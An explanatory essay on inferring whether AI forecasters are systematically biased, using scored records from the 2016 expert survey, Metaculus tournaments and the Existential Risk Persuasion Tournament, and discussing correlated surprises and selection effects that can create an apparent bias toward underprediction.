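# Inferring forecaster bias from a few correlated AI surprises

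## What it means for a forecaster to be biased

AI forecasts are claims, usually with probabilities attached, about future developments in AI, such as the best score on a test by a given date, the year a program will win a competition, or the revenue AI companies will earn. Since at least 2019, funders and researchers have paid people to make such forecasts and have scored them against events. Many proved too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The crowd expected the best AI system to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of hard high-school mathematics problems, by the end of June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the best score on that date was 50.3%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters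 (generalists with strong track records) had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

If forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low, a natural correction is to raise their current forecasts. The size of the correction should depend on how strong the evidence of bias is. That evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because the misses fall within a few years, many come from the same people, and they share causes such as the growth in computing power.

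### Errors, misses and bias

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast of the best MATH score a year later. His median in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The actual best score was 69.6% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*).

The signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, here 69.6 − 73 = −3.4 percentage points. It is positive when AI progress ran faster than the forecast and negative when it ran slower. (Some texts, such as the chapter *Error measures*, subtract the other way round.) On questions where a low number means fast progress, such as the year of some achievement, the sign has to be flipped. An error need not mean the forecaster made a mistake. A forecaster who gives exactly the right odds on a die will still miss most rolls, and the textbook chapter *Evaluating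 forecast accuracy* defines a forecast error as the unpredictable part of an observation.

Signed errors on different questions can't be added directly, because they may be in different units, such as 3.4 percentage points on a test and 14 billion dollars of revenue. An error of 3.4 points is also more serious for a forecaster who gave a narrow range than for one who gave a wide range. Dividing the signed error by the standard deviation of the forecaster's stated distribution corrects for both differences, and the result is called the standardised miss. Steinhardt did not state a standard deviation, but we can estimate it from his percentiles. If his distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the 35 points between its 10th and 90th percentiles cover 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 13.7 points. His standardised miss is −3.4 / 13.7, or about a quarter of a standard deviation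 on the slow side.

He also made a forecast for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. His median was 82%, with the middle half of his probability between 77% and 89%, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record with 86.4%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The signed error is +4.4 points and the standardised miss is about +0.49.

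*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as systematic error, whose direction and size one could in principle predict, and noise as error that nobody could predict. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who wrongly believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time. This person puts the chance of two heads in a row at 36% instead of 25%, and will overestimate it again in later games. The equivalent for AI forecasts is directional bias, written b, which is a lasting average signed error that would recur in new forecasts. Because questions differ in their units, it is convenient to measure b in standard deviations too.

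Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise in a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". It is feasible with several events, because bias shows in the average miss and noise in the scatter around it. Steinhardt's two misses average +0.12, and each is 0.37 from that average. The scatter is about three times as large as the supposed bias, so these misses don't show whether he tends to forecast too low or too high. He himself cautioned that he had only two cases.

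One point of vocabulary matters later. Satopää and colleagues use "noise" narrowly, for fluctuation in a forecaster's judgement that bears no relation to the outcome, and they treat missing information separately. For someone trying to estimate b, everything in a miss that would not recur is noise, including events that no one could have foreseen. This wider noise has two parts. A shared surprise, written s, is an unexpected development that pushes many errors the same way in one forecast round, meaning a set of forecasts that people made at about the same time and that came due over about the same period. A question-specific error, written u, belongs to one question alone. Hence:

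standardised miss = b + s + u

Only b justifies a standing correction to new forecasts. The trouble is that an observer sees the sum.

### The percentile check

Most forecasters on AI questions now give a whole distribution, which allows a finer test than averaging. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with relative frequency p. For a quantity such as a test score, we can test this by recording the percentile of the forecaster's distribution at which the actual outcome landed. Steinhardt's MATH result landed at his 41st percentile and his MMLU result at his 66th. (The bell-curve approximation above is close, putting them at the 40th and 69th.) Over many forecasts, one outcome in ten should land above a calibrated forecaster's 90th percentile. The same holds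 for each of the other tenths of the distribution, so a bar chart of the percentiles should be flat.

Suppose a group's forecasts are too low by half a standard deviation (an assumed figure) but otherwise sound. Outcomes will land above the group's median 69% of the time instead of half the time. About 22% will fall in the top tenth of the stated distributions and only about 4% in the bottom tenth. The chart's bars then rise from left to right, a shape that the software guide *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes as a triangle. If the stated ranges are too narrow, outcomes land too often at both extremes and the chart is U-shaped. If the ranges are too wide, the chart has a hump in the middle. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists these shapes as standard diagnostics.

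This check has a weakness that matters a great deal for AI, because the usual statistical tests for flatness treat outcomes as independent. The chart is expected to be flat over many outcomes, but *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* notes that errors in forecasts from the same date may be correlated, which can violate the assumptions of such a test. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) shows that correlation over time also affects a closely related chart that weather researchers use to check their forecasts. A lopsided chart from one forecast round may therefore reflect a single year in which outcomes were unusually high or low, rather than a biased forecaster.

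### Four friends and one coin

Suppose someone suspects that a coin has two heads, and four friends each call to say that it came up heads. If each friend tossed the coin separately, the calls are considerable evidence for the suspicion. A fair coin gives four heads in a row one time in sixteen and a two-headed coin always does, so the calls are sixteen times as probable if the coin has two heads as if it is fair. If the friends all watched the same toss, the calls are only twice as probable, because they all report one result.

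Now suppose the friends stood some way off and each might have misread the coin. More friends would then help establish how that toss landed. But even if a hundred friends settled that it was heads, we would still have only one toss as evidence of whether the coin is fair, and learning more would require tossing it again.

In the forecasting case, the coin is the group of forecasters, the toss is the period in which their forecasts came due, and the friends are the questions. Scoring more questions from one round brings the average of the question-specific errors closer to zero, so it gives a more precise estimate of b + s but does not separate b from s. Real misses lie between the two extremes, since a surprise in language models may affect a mathematics test strongly and a robotics test hardly at all. Statisticians express the degree of overlap as an effective sample size, the number of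 independent misses that would carry as much information about the average as the correlated ones.

### Three explanations of the same run of misses

Suppose a group of forecasters answers ten questions about AI in the same month. All ten outcomes land above the group's medians, and several land above its 90th percentiles. If the forecasters were calibrated and the questions unrelated, all ten would land above the medians about once in a thousand tries. This result has at least three possible explanations.

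The forecasters may have a lasting bias. They may rely on the last few years' pace while progress accelerates, or distrust any number that sounds extravagant. If they have such a bias, the next forecast, on a new question in a new round, will probably miss in the same direction, by b on average. Shifting the whole distribution upwards by b corrects for this. With a bias of half a standard deviation and a spread like Steinhardt's on MATH, the median should rise by about 7 points.

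Alternatively, one shared surprise may have raised all ten outcomes. The MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text. Steinhardt calculated in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* that adding Minerva's strength in science and mathematics to the leading model on MMLU would raise that score by 6.7 points. If so, open forecasts made before the surprise will also tend to be too low, because the same development will raise their outcomes too. New forecasts by people who have taken it into account will be equally likely to be too high or too low, so shifting them upwards would make them worse. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast fits this pattern, though it is only one case. He listed his past underestimates among the reasons to adjust upwards, and the MATH result then came in slightly below his median.

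Finally, the forecasters may have stated ranges that were too narrow. Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, and the Hypermind software had capped the spread that forecasters could enter for some questions. Suppose that the stated standard deviation is half of what it should be. Outcomes then fall above the stated 90th percentile 26% of the time instead of 10%, and below the stated 10th percentile just as often. The next forecast should therefore miss by more than its stated range allows, in an unpredictable direction, and the right correction is to widen the range without moving the median.

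Ranges that are too narrow explain the size of misses but not their direction, so on their own they are a poor explanation for ten results on the same side. But they can make an ordinary shared surprise look extraordinary. If the stated spread is half as wide as it should be, a shared surprise of one true standard deviation looks like two to an observer who trusts the stated spread. A lasting bias, a shared surprise and narrow ranges can also all be present at once. Telling a lasting bias from a shared surprise takes misses from more than one round, because within a single round the two have the same effect on every average.

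### Whose bias, and about what

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied the percentile check to 69 resolved questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a platform that combines the predictions of many volunteers. The outcomes as a whole looked evenly spread, with no evidence of bias. Sorting the questions by subject showed that the crowd had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers, and that these errors cancelled in the total. The same problem is known in weather forecasting, where *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* points out that unreliable forecasts can still produce a flat histogram.

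Forecasters' errors differ by group as well as by subject. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened on four AI questions, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Both groups erred in the opposite direction on climate technology, expecting companies to capture far more carbon dioxide directly from the air than they did. So the superforecasters' low probabilities on AI do not reflect a general reluctance to believe in technical progress, or at least not one that extends to climate technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to a survey about 2025, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, predicted some AI test results very closely and overestimated public concern about AI. They also predicted that three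 leading AI companies would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it turned out to be $30.4 billion.

The pattern also appears outside AI. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that stock analysts' bias varied between economic sectors and over time. It was strong in the early 1990s, almost absent in 1993–95, larger again during the internet bubble and small after 2003, so even a real bias may be temporary.

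In their model, Satopää and colleagues assign one bias to each group of forecasters, assuming that members make different individual forecasts but share the same expected error. Any estimate of b requires deciding which forecasters and which questions to group together. The claim "forecasters are biased" cannot be checked until both are specified, as in "superforecasters underpredict scores on AI tests two years ahead." That claim may be true even if the same superforecasters overpredict the spread of carbon capture.

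## What the scored forecasts show

Three large sets of AI forecasts made between 2016 and 2022 have come due, at least in part. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a tournament on Metaculus in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. AI systems have already passed many of the levels the questions asked about. The forecasts are still useful for checking whether forecasters tend to expect slower AI progress than occurs, because people recorded them in advance and a scorer later assessed every question that could be settled, including the unremarkable ones.

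### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the survey in full. Besides its better-known questions about human-level machine intelligence, the survey asked about 32 narrower tasks, including folding laundry, writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and winning at StarCraft. Each respondent saw four of these tasks, picked at random. Some estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The survey counted a task as feasible when a top-funded lab that wanted to build such a system would need under a year to do it.

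According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), 352 researchers responded to the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016. With four tasks per respondent and two question formats, each median is based on at most about 22 people on average. The survey team's 2017 paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, pointed out that respondents expected AI to do many of the tasks within a decade, so events would show how reliable the experts were.

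Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ran such a test. He checked which tasks AI systems had publicly accomplished by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a lab might need a year to carry out a feasible task, he compared these achievements with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He used only the answers given as years, because the earliest date in the other format was still more than three years away.

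He judged that AI had accomplished 10 of the 32 tasks, and that the median forecasts implied about 9. If the tasks were independent, luck alone would typically move the count by about two either way, so the forecasts look about right. But his 90% confidence interval for the count ran from 7 to 15, and a true count of 15 would be about two and a half standard deviations above the forecasts, which would clearly be underprediction. He thought his count was probably conservative, because labs may have reached some milestones without announcing them.

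Sorting his verdicts by the probability that the experts had given shows where the forecasts did well:

- Of the four tasks with less than a 10% chance, AI had accomplished none.
- Of the 20 with a chance between 10% and 49%, it had accomplished six.
- Of the seven between 50% and 89%, it had accomplished three.
- It had accomplished the single task above that, winning the World Series of Poker.

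Four tasks had passed their even-odds date without being achieved. Three were games (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after 20 minutes of training) and the fourth was folding laundry. Most of the six tasks achieved despite less than even odds involved language or code, such as writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The pooled count is level because errors in the two directions offset each other.

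He summarised the forecasts with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random gets 0.33. The experts got 0.21. That is a modest result, since a forecaster who knew in advance that 31% of the tasks would arrive, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21.

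### Moving every forecast earlier or later

If the experts had a lasting tendency to expect AI too late, their forecasts should have scored better with every date moved earlier. Levermore tested this by multiplying and dividing all the years by 1.2 and by 1.5, which changes the overall pace but keeps the order of the tasks, and rescoring the forecasts each time. The original forecasts scored better than all four altered versions.

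His arithmetic can be checked because he published the full list of tasks, dates and verdicts. He rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, so a task with a 10% date of three years and a 50% date of ten years counted as 10% between those dates. The table shows his scores next to a recalculation from that list, in which a task that had not reached its 10% date counts as 0%.

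| Change to every forecast | Brier score reported | Brier score recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in the summary) | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The recalculation matches his scores for the original forecasts and the slower versions, and gives somewhat better scores to the faster ones. The original forecasts still score best. The reported figures suggest that moving the dates forward by half worsens the score more than moving them back by half, but the recalculated figures show a similar penalty for both.

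Part of even this penalty comes from rounding. The experts gave thirteen of the tasks a 10% chance of happening within exactly five years. Making the dates 1.2 times later moves those five years to six, past the cutoff, and the rounding rule then drops all thirteen forecasts from 10% to zero. Four of those tasks had happened, which accounts for about half of the damage to the later version's score. With smooth probability curves the score would change less, and the case for the experts' exact timing would be weaker. Individual verdicts also affect the score. After readers challenged the scorer on StarCraft and on explaining game play, he reversed both judgements, and the experts' score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

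The result also depends on which half of the survey's respondents one scores. AI Impacts found that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event within a number of years than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. For writing a top-forty song, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said 10 years, while those asked for the probability within 10 years said 27.5%. Levermore checked ten tasks and found a less regular effect, with the probability format giving later forecasts on five, the same on three and earlier ones on two. Still, two random halves of one profession, answering in the same weeks, could show different measured biases because of the wording, so part of the measured bias may come from the questionnaire rather than the forecasters.

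The cutoff date is a further weakness. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a few weeks after the scoring. Levermore later told a reader of the LessWrong version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, that he thought GPT-4 met the milestone for high-school essays, which he had marked as unmet. The median respondent also gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within 15 years, or by 2031. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the school-level mathematics olympiad in July 2025. The contests differ, so this result does not settle the Putnam forecast, but it gives little reason to think the experts expected progress too soon.

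For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median respondent's even-odds date fell within ten years of the survey, by the middle of 2026. Only eight of those dates had passed at the time of the scoring. A count at the ten-year mark would therefore be a much stronger test of the survey, and the result could be different.

AI researchers had changed some of their 2016 forecasts by late 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field again. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and forecasts for assembling any LEGO set and composing a top-forty song also moved earlier. The team wrote again to all 352 of the original respondents and could match 49 of them individually. Those 49 moved their date for high-level machine intelligence later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant. If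 the 2016 forecasts for writing and music were too late, the profession had begun to correct them within three and a half years, before any of the large language models that most people remember as the surprise.

### The missing forecasts about Go

People often cite the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, over the champion Lee Sedol as an example of AI progress arriving earlier than expected. Scoring that claim requires a forecast with a date and a probability, written down before the match. The 2016 survey can't provide one because it opened about two months after the match. Its question on Go took AlphaGo's strength for granted and was about when a program would defeat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. For comparison, the survey noted that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred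 million against itself.

The median answers for the Go task were 3.5 years for a 10% chance, 8.5 for even odds and 19.5 for 90%. Levermore marked the task as unmet in February 2023, when the experts' probability was still below one half. So on the only Go question in the scored record, the forecasters did not underpredict progress. None of the scored sets contains a forecast of ordinary Go from before the match, so the most famous surprise in games isn't counted in the scores. People's memories of being surprised can't replace such a forecast, because they don't include a stated distribution to measure the error against.

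Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts of Atari scores and later judged them decent and reasonably well calibrated. He had not computed a score, and he warned that he might be a biased judge. For 2017 he attached probabilities to his predictions in advance. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers. He did worse where he had relied on a few bullish experts or on a sense that a subfield was "hot". This is one person's record over one year, but he attributed some of his errors to too much enthusiasm, which constant underprediction would not explain.

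### Opposite errors in the Metaculus tournament

The tournament Prieto analysed asked 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them could be resolved unambiguously. Between 25 and 100 people forecast each question, and cash prizes gave them some incentive to be careful. Prieto evaluated the platform's own aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, as it stood when each question closed.

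He used the percentile check, after reversing the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress. He then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to see whether the 69 percentiles were evenly spread. The test measures the widest gap between the share of outcomes below each percentile and the share that calibration implies. The gap was too small to reject an even spread at the 5% level.

Failing to reject calibration does not confirm it. With 69 independent outcomes, the test rejects calibration only when the gap reaches about 0.16. If a crowd's bell-shaped forecasts were all too low by 0.3 standard deviations, the true gap would be only about 0.12, so the test could easily miss the bias. Shared causes among the outcomes would weaken the test further.

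The level total combined the opposite errors already described, with test scores underestimated and computing and paper counts overestimated. The questions fell into four categories:

- scores on AI tests
- computing, such as the price-performance of the best graphics chips and the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers
- the number of research papers in various subfields of machine learning
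- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

Prieto computed the average percentile for each category, with a 95% confidence interval. The interval for test scores did not overlap with those for computing and papers, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. He then used a regression to compare the average percentile for each of the other three categories with the average for test scores. All three were lower, with p-values below 0.01. The crowd's forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the error.

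The interpretation of these results depends on what counts as AI progress. Prieto doubted that some of the indicators other than test scores measured it. Most of the top 500 supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Six-month paper counts may reflect conference deadlines more than growth in the field. On this view, the test scores are the real measure, and the crowd underestimated progress. The opposing argument is that the organisers chose all four categories in advance as signs of AI progress, and that dropping the inconvenient ones after seeing the results almost guarantees finding a bias. At least some of the error in the computing forecasts also had little to do with anyone's view of AI. Prices of graphics chips jumped, probably because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

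The largest misses came from computing, economic indicators and tests on text and images, and Prieto saw no obvious common cause. None struck him as a near miss, such as one caused by a record-breaking paper appearing the day before the deadline. When the crowd overestimated progress, it tended to do so by a wide margin, and the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. This suggests that some of the ranges were too narrow, in addition to any error in the medians.

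The tournament's forecasts were less accurate than is usual on Metaculus. The platform uses a logarithmic score, on which spreading probability evenly over the permitted range earns zero. The average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Accuracy did not depend on how far ahead a question looked or on how many people answered it. If individual carelessness had caused the errors, one would expect larger crowds to do better, although Prieto thought that adding people to a crowd of 25 would help little.

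Metaculus had run a smaller series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, away from the site's main page. The participants were top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 questions that have resolved, 23 were yes-or-no and 11 were numerical. Prieto found no evidence of bias on either kind, though there were too few questions to split by subject. The average score on the numerical questions was 1.77, much better than in the later tournament. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that the forecasts leaned towards faster progress.

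Metaculus's own review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, covered 152 resolved questions (64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical) and reported that the forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. The review adds less evidence than these counts suggest, because the analyses draw on the same platform and, to some extent, the same questions.

### Surprises of 2022 to 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the record most often cited for underprediction. It gathered 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts, and made their last updates on 31 October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.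 Those 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI.

Four of the AI results surprised both groups: the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts), and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each result, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported it. The last column converts each probability into a standardised miss. This assumes that the probability is the chance of a result at least that good and that the forecasts were bell-shaped.

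| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Implied standardised miss (superforecasters / experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | +1.3 / +0.8 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | +1.5 / +0.7 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | +0.8 / +0.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | +2.0 / +1.4 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | +1.4 / +0.7 |

The assumption behind the last column may be wrong. The institute's summary calls these figures probabilities "assigned" to the "achieved outcomes", which for a test score could mean either the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one or the chance of a score in some band around it, say between 85% and 90%. If it means the chance of a score in a band, a low probability need not indicate a miss. For example, a forecaster whose median is exactly right and whose distribution has a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumed figure) gives only 20%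 to a five-point band centred on the outcome, about what the superforecasters gave on QuALITY.

The institute reports that language models scored well above what participants anticipated, so the direction of the errors is clear. The size of the errors on the three tests is uncertain, and anyone who uses the implied misses should say so. The olympiad figure is easier to interpret because the question asked for a year, so 2.3% is most naturally read as the chance of a gold medal by 2025.

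The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the domain experts' was 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times as much.

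In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts may have understood AI better, as the AI results alone would suggest. But given the climate results, it seems at least as likely that specialists are more hopeful about their technology than outsiders are, and that the hopeful forecasts happened to be closer on AI. We can't tell from four AI questions which explanation is right.

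Neither group was clearly more accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters of both kinds did no better than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would presumably have done badly on AI test scores, which kept rising. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even these medians beat the trend rule.

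### How many periods the record covers

Set side by side, the records look large in every respect except one.

| Record | Forecasters | Questions scored | Subject areas | Separate periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey of AI researchers | 352 | 32 | language, vision, games, robotics, mathematics, writing and music | 1 (mid-2016 to early 2023) |
| Metaculus series of 2019–20 | top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts | 34 | AI progress | 1 (from 2019–20) |
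| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | 25 to 100 per question | 69 of 111 | test scores, computing, paper counts, economic indicators | 1, or 2 if split by due date (to mid-2023) |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | 38 of 172 | AI, climate technology, nuclear and biological weapons | 1 (2022 to mid-2025) |

The forecasts cover 173 questions, some unrelated to AI, across four or five overlapping periods. Both Metaculus sets cover the early 2020s, as does the second half of the 2016 survey's period. Counting each year only once leaves perhaps three separate periods: 2016 to about 2020, about 2020 to 2022, and 2022 to mid-2025. In the first two, the pooled forecasts were roughly balanced between overprediction and underprediction. The clear run of underprediction on AI comes from the third period and is based on four questions.

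The rows also differ in who made the forecasts and what they were about, so a change between periods could reflect the time, the people or the questions. None of these scorings tracks the same group on one kind of question through several periods. Steinhardt's forecasting contests on test scores, which began in 2021, come closer because he repeated them. According to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

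## How the choice of cases can create an apparent bias

Four AI results make up the clearest run of underprediction in the scored record. One of them, the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came from a question that asked in what year AI would achieve it. The Forecasting Research Institute could score that question in 2025 because AI systems had reached gold-medal level. The same tournament asked for the date of the first advanced AI, and that question is still open. If no system had reached gold by 2025, the olympiad question would presumably be open too, and forecasters who had expected a long wait would have received no credit for it. The record therefore includes surprisingly early results sooner than surprisingly late ones, which can make unbiased forecasters appear to underpredict AI progress.

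### Early arrivals come first

Suppose forecasters list 20 milestones and give each even odds of arriving within 10 years, with a constant chance of arrival per year (all these numbers are assumed). Suppose also that they are exactly right. The chance that a milestone is still outstanding then halves every 10 years, so after t years it is 2^(−t/10). After 3 years it is 0.81. By then, 19% of the milestones, or 3.75 of the 20, have arrived on average.

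Those three or four milestones all arrived at least seven years before their median dates, and their average signed error is about +8.6 years. Anyone who collects the arrivals will find several that came much earlier than forecast and none that came late, because no milestone can be late until year 10. The imbalance fades only gradually. After 20 years, about 15 milestones have arrived, 10 early and 5 late.

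The remedy is to count all 20 milestones. The forecasts imply 3.75 arrivals by year 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 if the milestones are independent, so four arrivals are about what correct forecasts predict. Eight would be real evidence of underprediction, since correct forecasts lead to eight or more only about 2% of the time. The milestones that haven't arrived also help estimate the true pace. Four arrivals after an average of 1.4 years, plus 16 milestones that have each waited 3 years, make about 54 milestone-years of waiting, or one arrival per 13.5 milestone-years. At a constant chance per year, that implies a median wait of 9.3 years, close to the true median of 10.

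Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low until all the due dates had passed, and only then looked right. He then examined 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had due dates after that month, and in all 35 the event had happened, since nothing else could have resolved them early. Including these 1.7% of questions raised the frequency of events, at a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points. Sorting events by how long they took doesn't remove the problem because, according to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have predicted the quick events too late and the slow ones too early.

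Lehmann's simplest remedy is to discard every question whose due date is still ahead, but this can exclude resolved questions for decades. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), about the school-level programming contest, could have stayed open until the end of 2079, so a strict filter would exclude it until then, even though it resolved in February 2025, about ten months before the crowd's median date. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a distribution over dates, because a scorer can then read off the probability of arrival by any scoring date, including for questions still open.

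This effect has shaped at least one well-known assessment. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded AI Impacts' summer 2022 survey of AI researchers, which reused the 32 tasks from an earlier survey. He counted nine tasks that had arrived before their median dates and none on time or late. But the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could yet have been late, and the zero is uninformative.

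By Alexander's reading, the experts had given eight of the nine arrivals less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If no other task had more than a 10% chance (an assumption), the forecasts implied at most about three arrivals. Three of the nine, including poker and simple Python code, had happened before the survey began, so respondents were wrong about the present. That leaves six arrivals, when the forecasts for the remaining tasks implied three at most. This still looks like underprediction, though a single system, ChatGPT, accounted for five of the six.

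The 2016 survey contains something close to the 20-milestone example. Fifteen of its tasks had a median of exactly 10 years, and Levermore judged that six of them had arrived by early 2023. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, we would expect about five arrivals within the 5.5 years he allowed, so six would be unremarkable. But for most of these tasks, the experts had put only a 10% chance on the first five years. Drawing straight lines between their stated dates gives about 2.3 expected arrivals, so their forecasts for these tasks were too slow. For the other 17 tasks, the same calculation gives about seven expected arrivals, and four came. You can't tell from the median alone whether an early arrival is a surprise, because that also depends on how much probability the forecaster put on the first few years.

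Choosing cases because an event has happened pushes the estimate towards underprediction whenever the event is a sign of progress. Fixing the list in advance does not remove this effect unless the scorer also counts the forecasts that are still unresolved. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* reviews forecasts for the end of 2026 about five months early. It could already mark one as decisively achieved, because several AI systems had perfect scores at the July 2026 olympiad, but a forecast that has not yet been met cannot decisively fail until December.

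### Memorable surprises

Most people who say that forecasters underestimate AI are relying on examples rather than a scored list of forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls AI researchers' past estimates too pessimistic. The only missed date it gives is for writing simple Python code, which it says researchers in 2022 expected AI to do around 2027. (Alexander's table gives 2025.) It also notes that researchers moved most of their estimates earlier the following year, but a revision doesn't show that the earlier estimate was wrong. People are less likely to cite cases where AI progressed more slowly than forecast. In 2016, AI researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2022. Alexander found that it had not, but few people cite this as evidence about forecasters.

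If a forecaster's bell-shaped forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the outcomes that land more than one standard deviation above the median miss it by an average of +1.5 standard deviations. Suppose people remember every fast surprise of that size but only half of the equally large slow ones (again an assumed figure). The remembered misses then average +0.5 standard deviations, although the forecaster has no bias.

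*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* describes how even calibrated forecasts look too mild if people examine forecasts only after extreme events. A forecaster who expects this also has a reason to exaggerate, since nobody will examine the forecast if the extreme event doesn't happen. The paper recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and averaging the outcomes in each group, so that uneventful cases count too.

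People probably remember the times AI progress beat forecasts better than the times it fell short, because a breakthrough has a date and an announcement and a milestone that fails to arrive has neither. But a collection of famous predictions can over-represent the shortfalls. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions, and had settled five of eleven by September 2026. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal was correct. The other four had expected too much too soon, including Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

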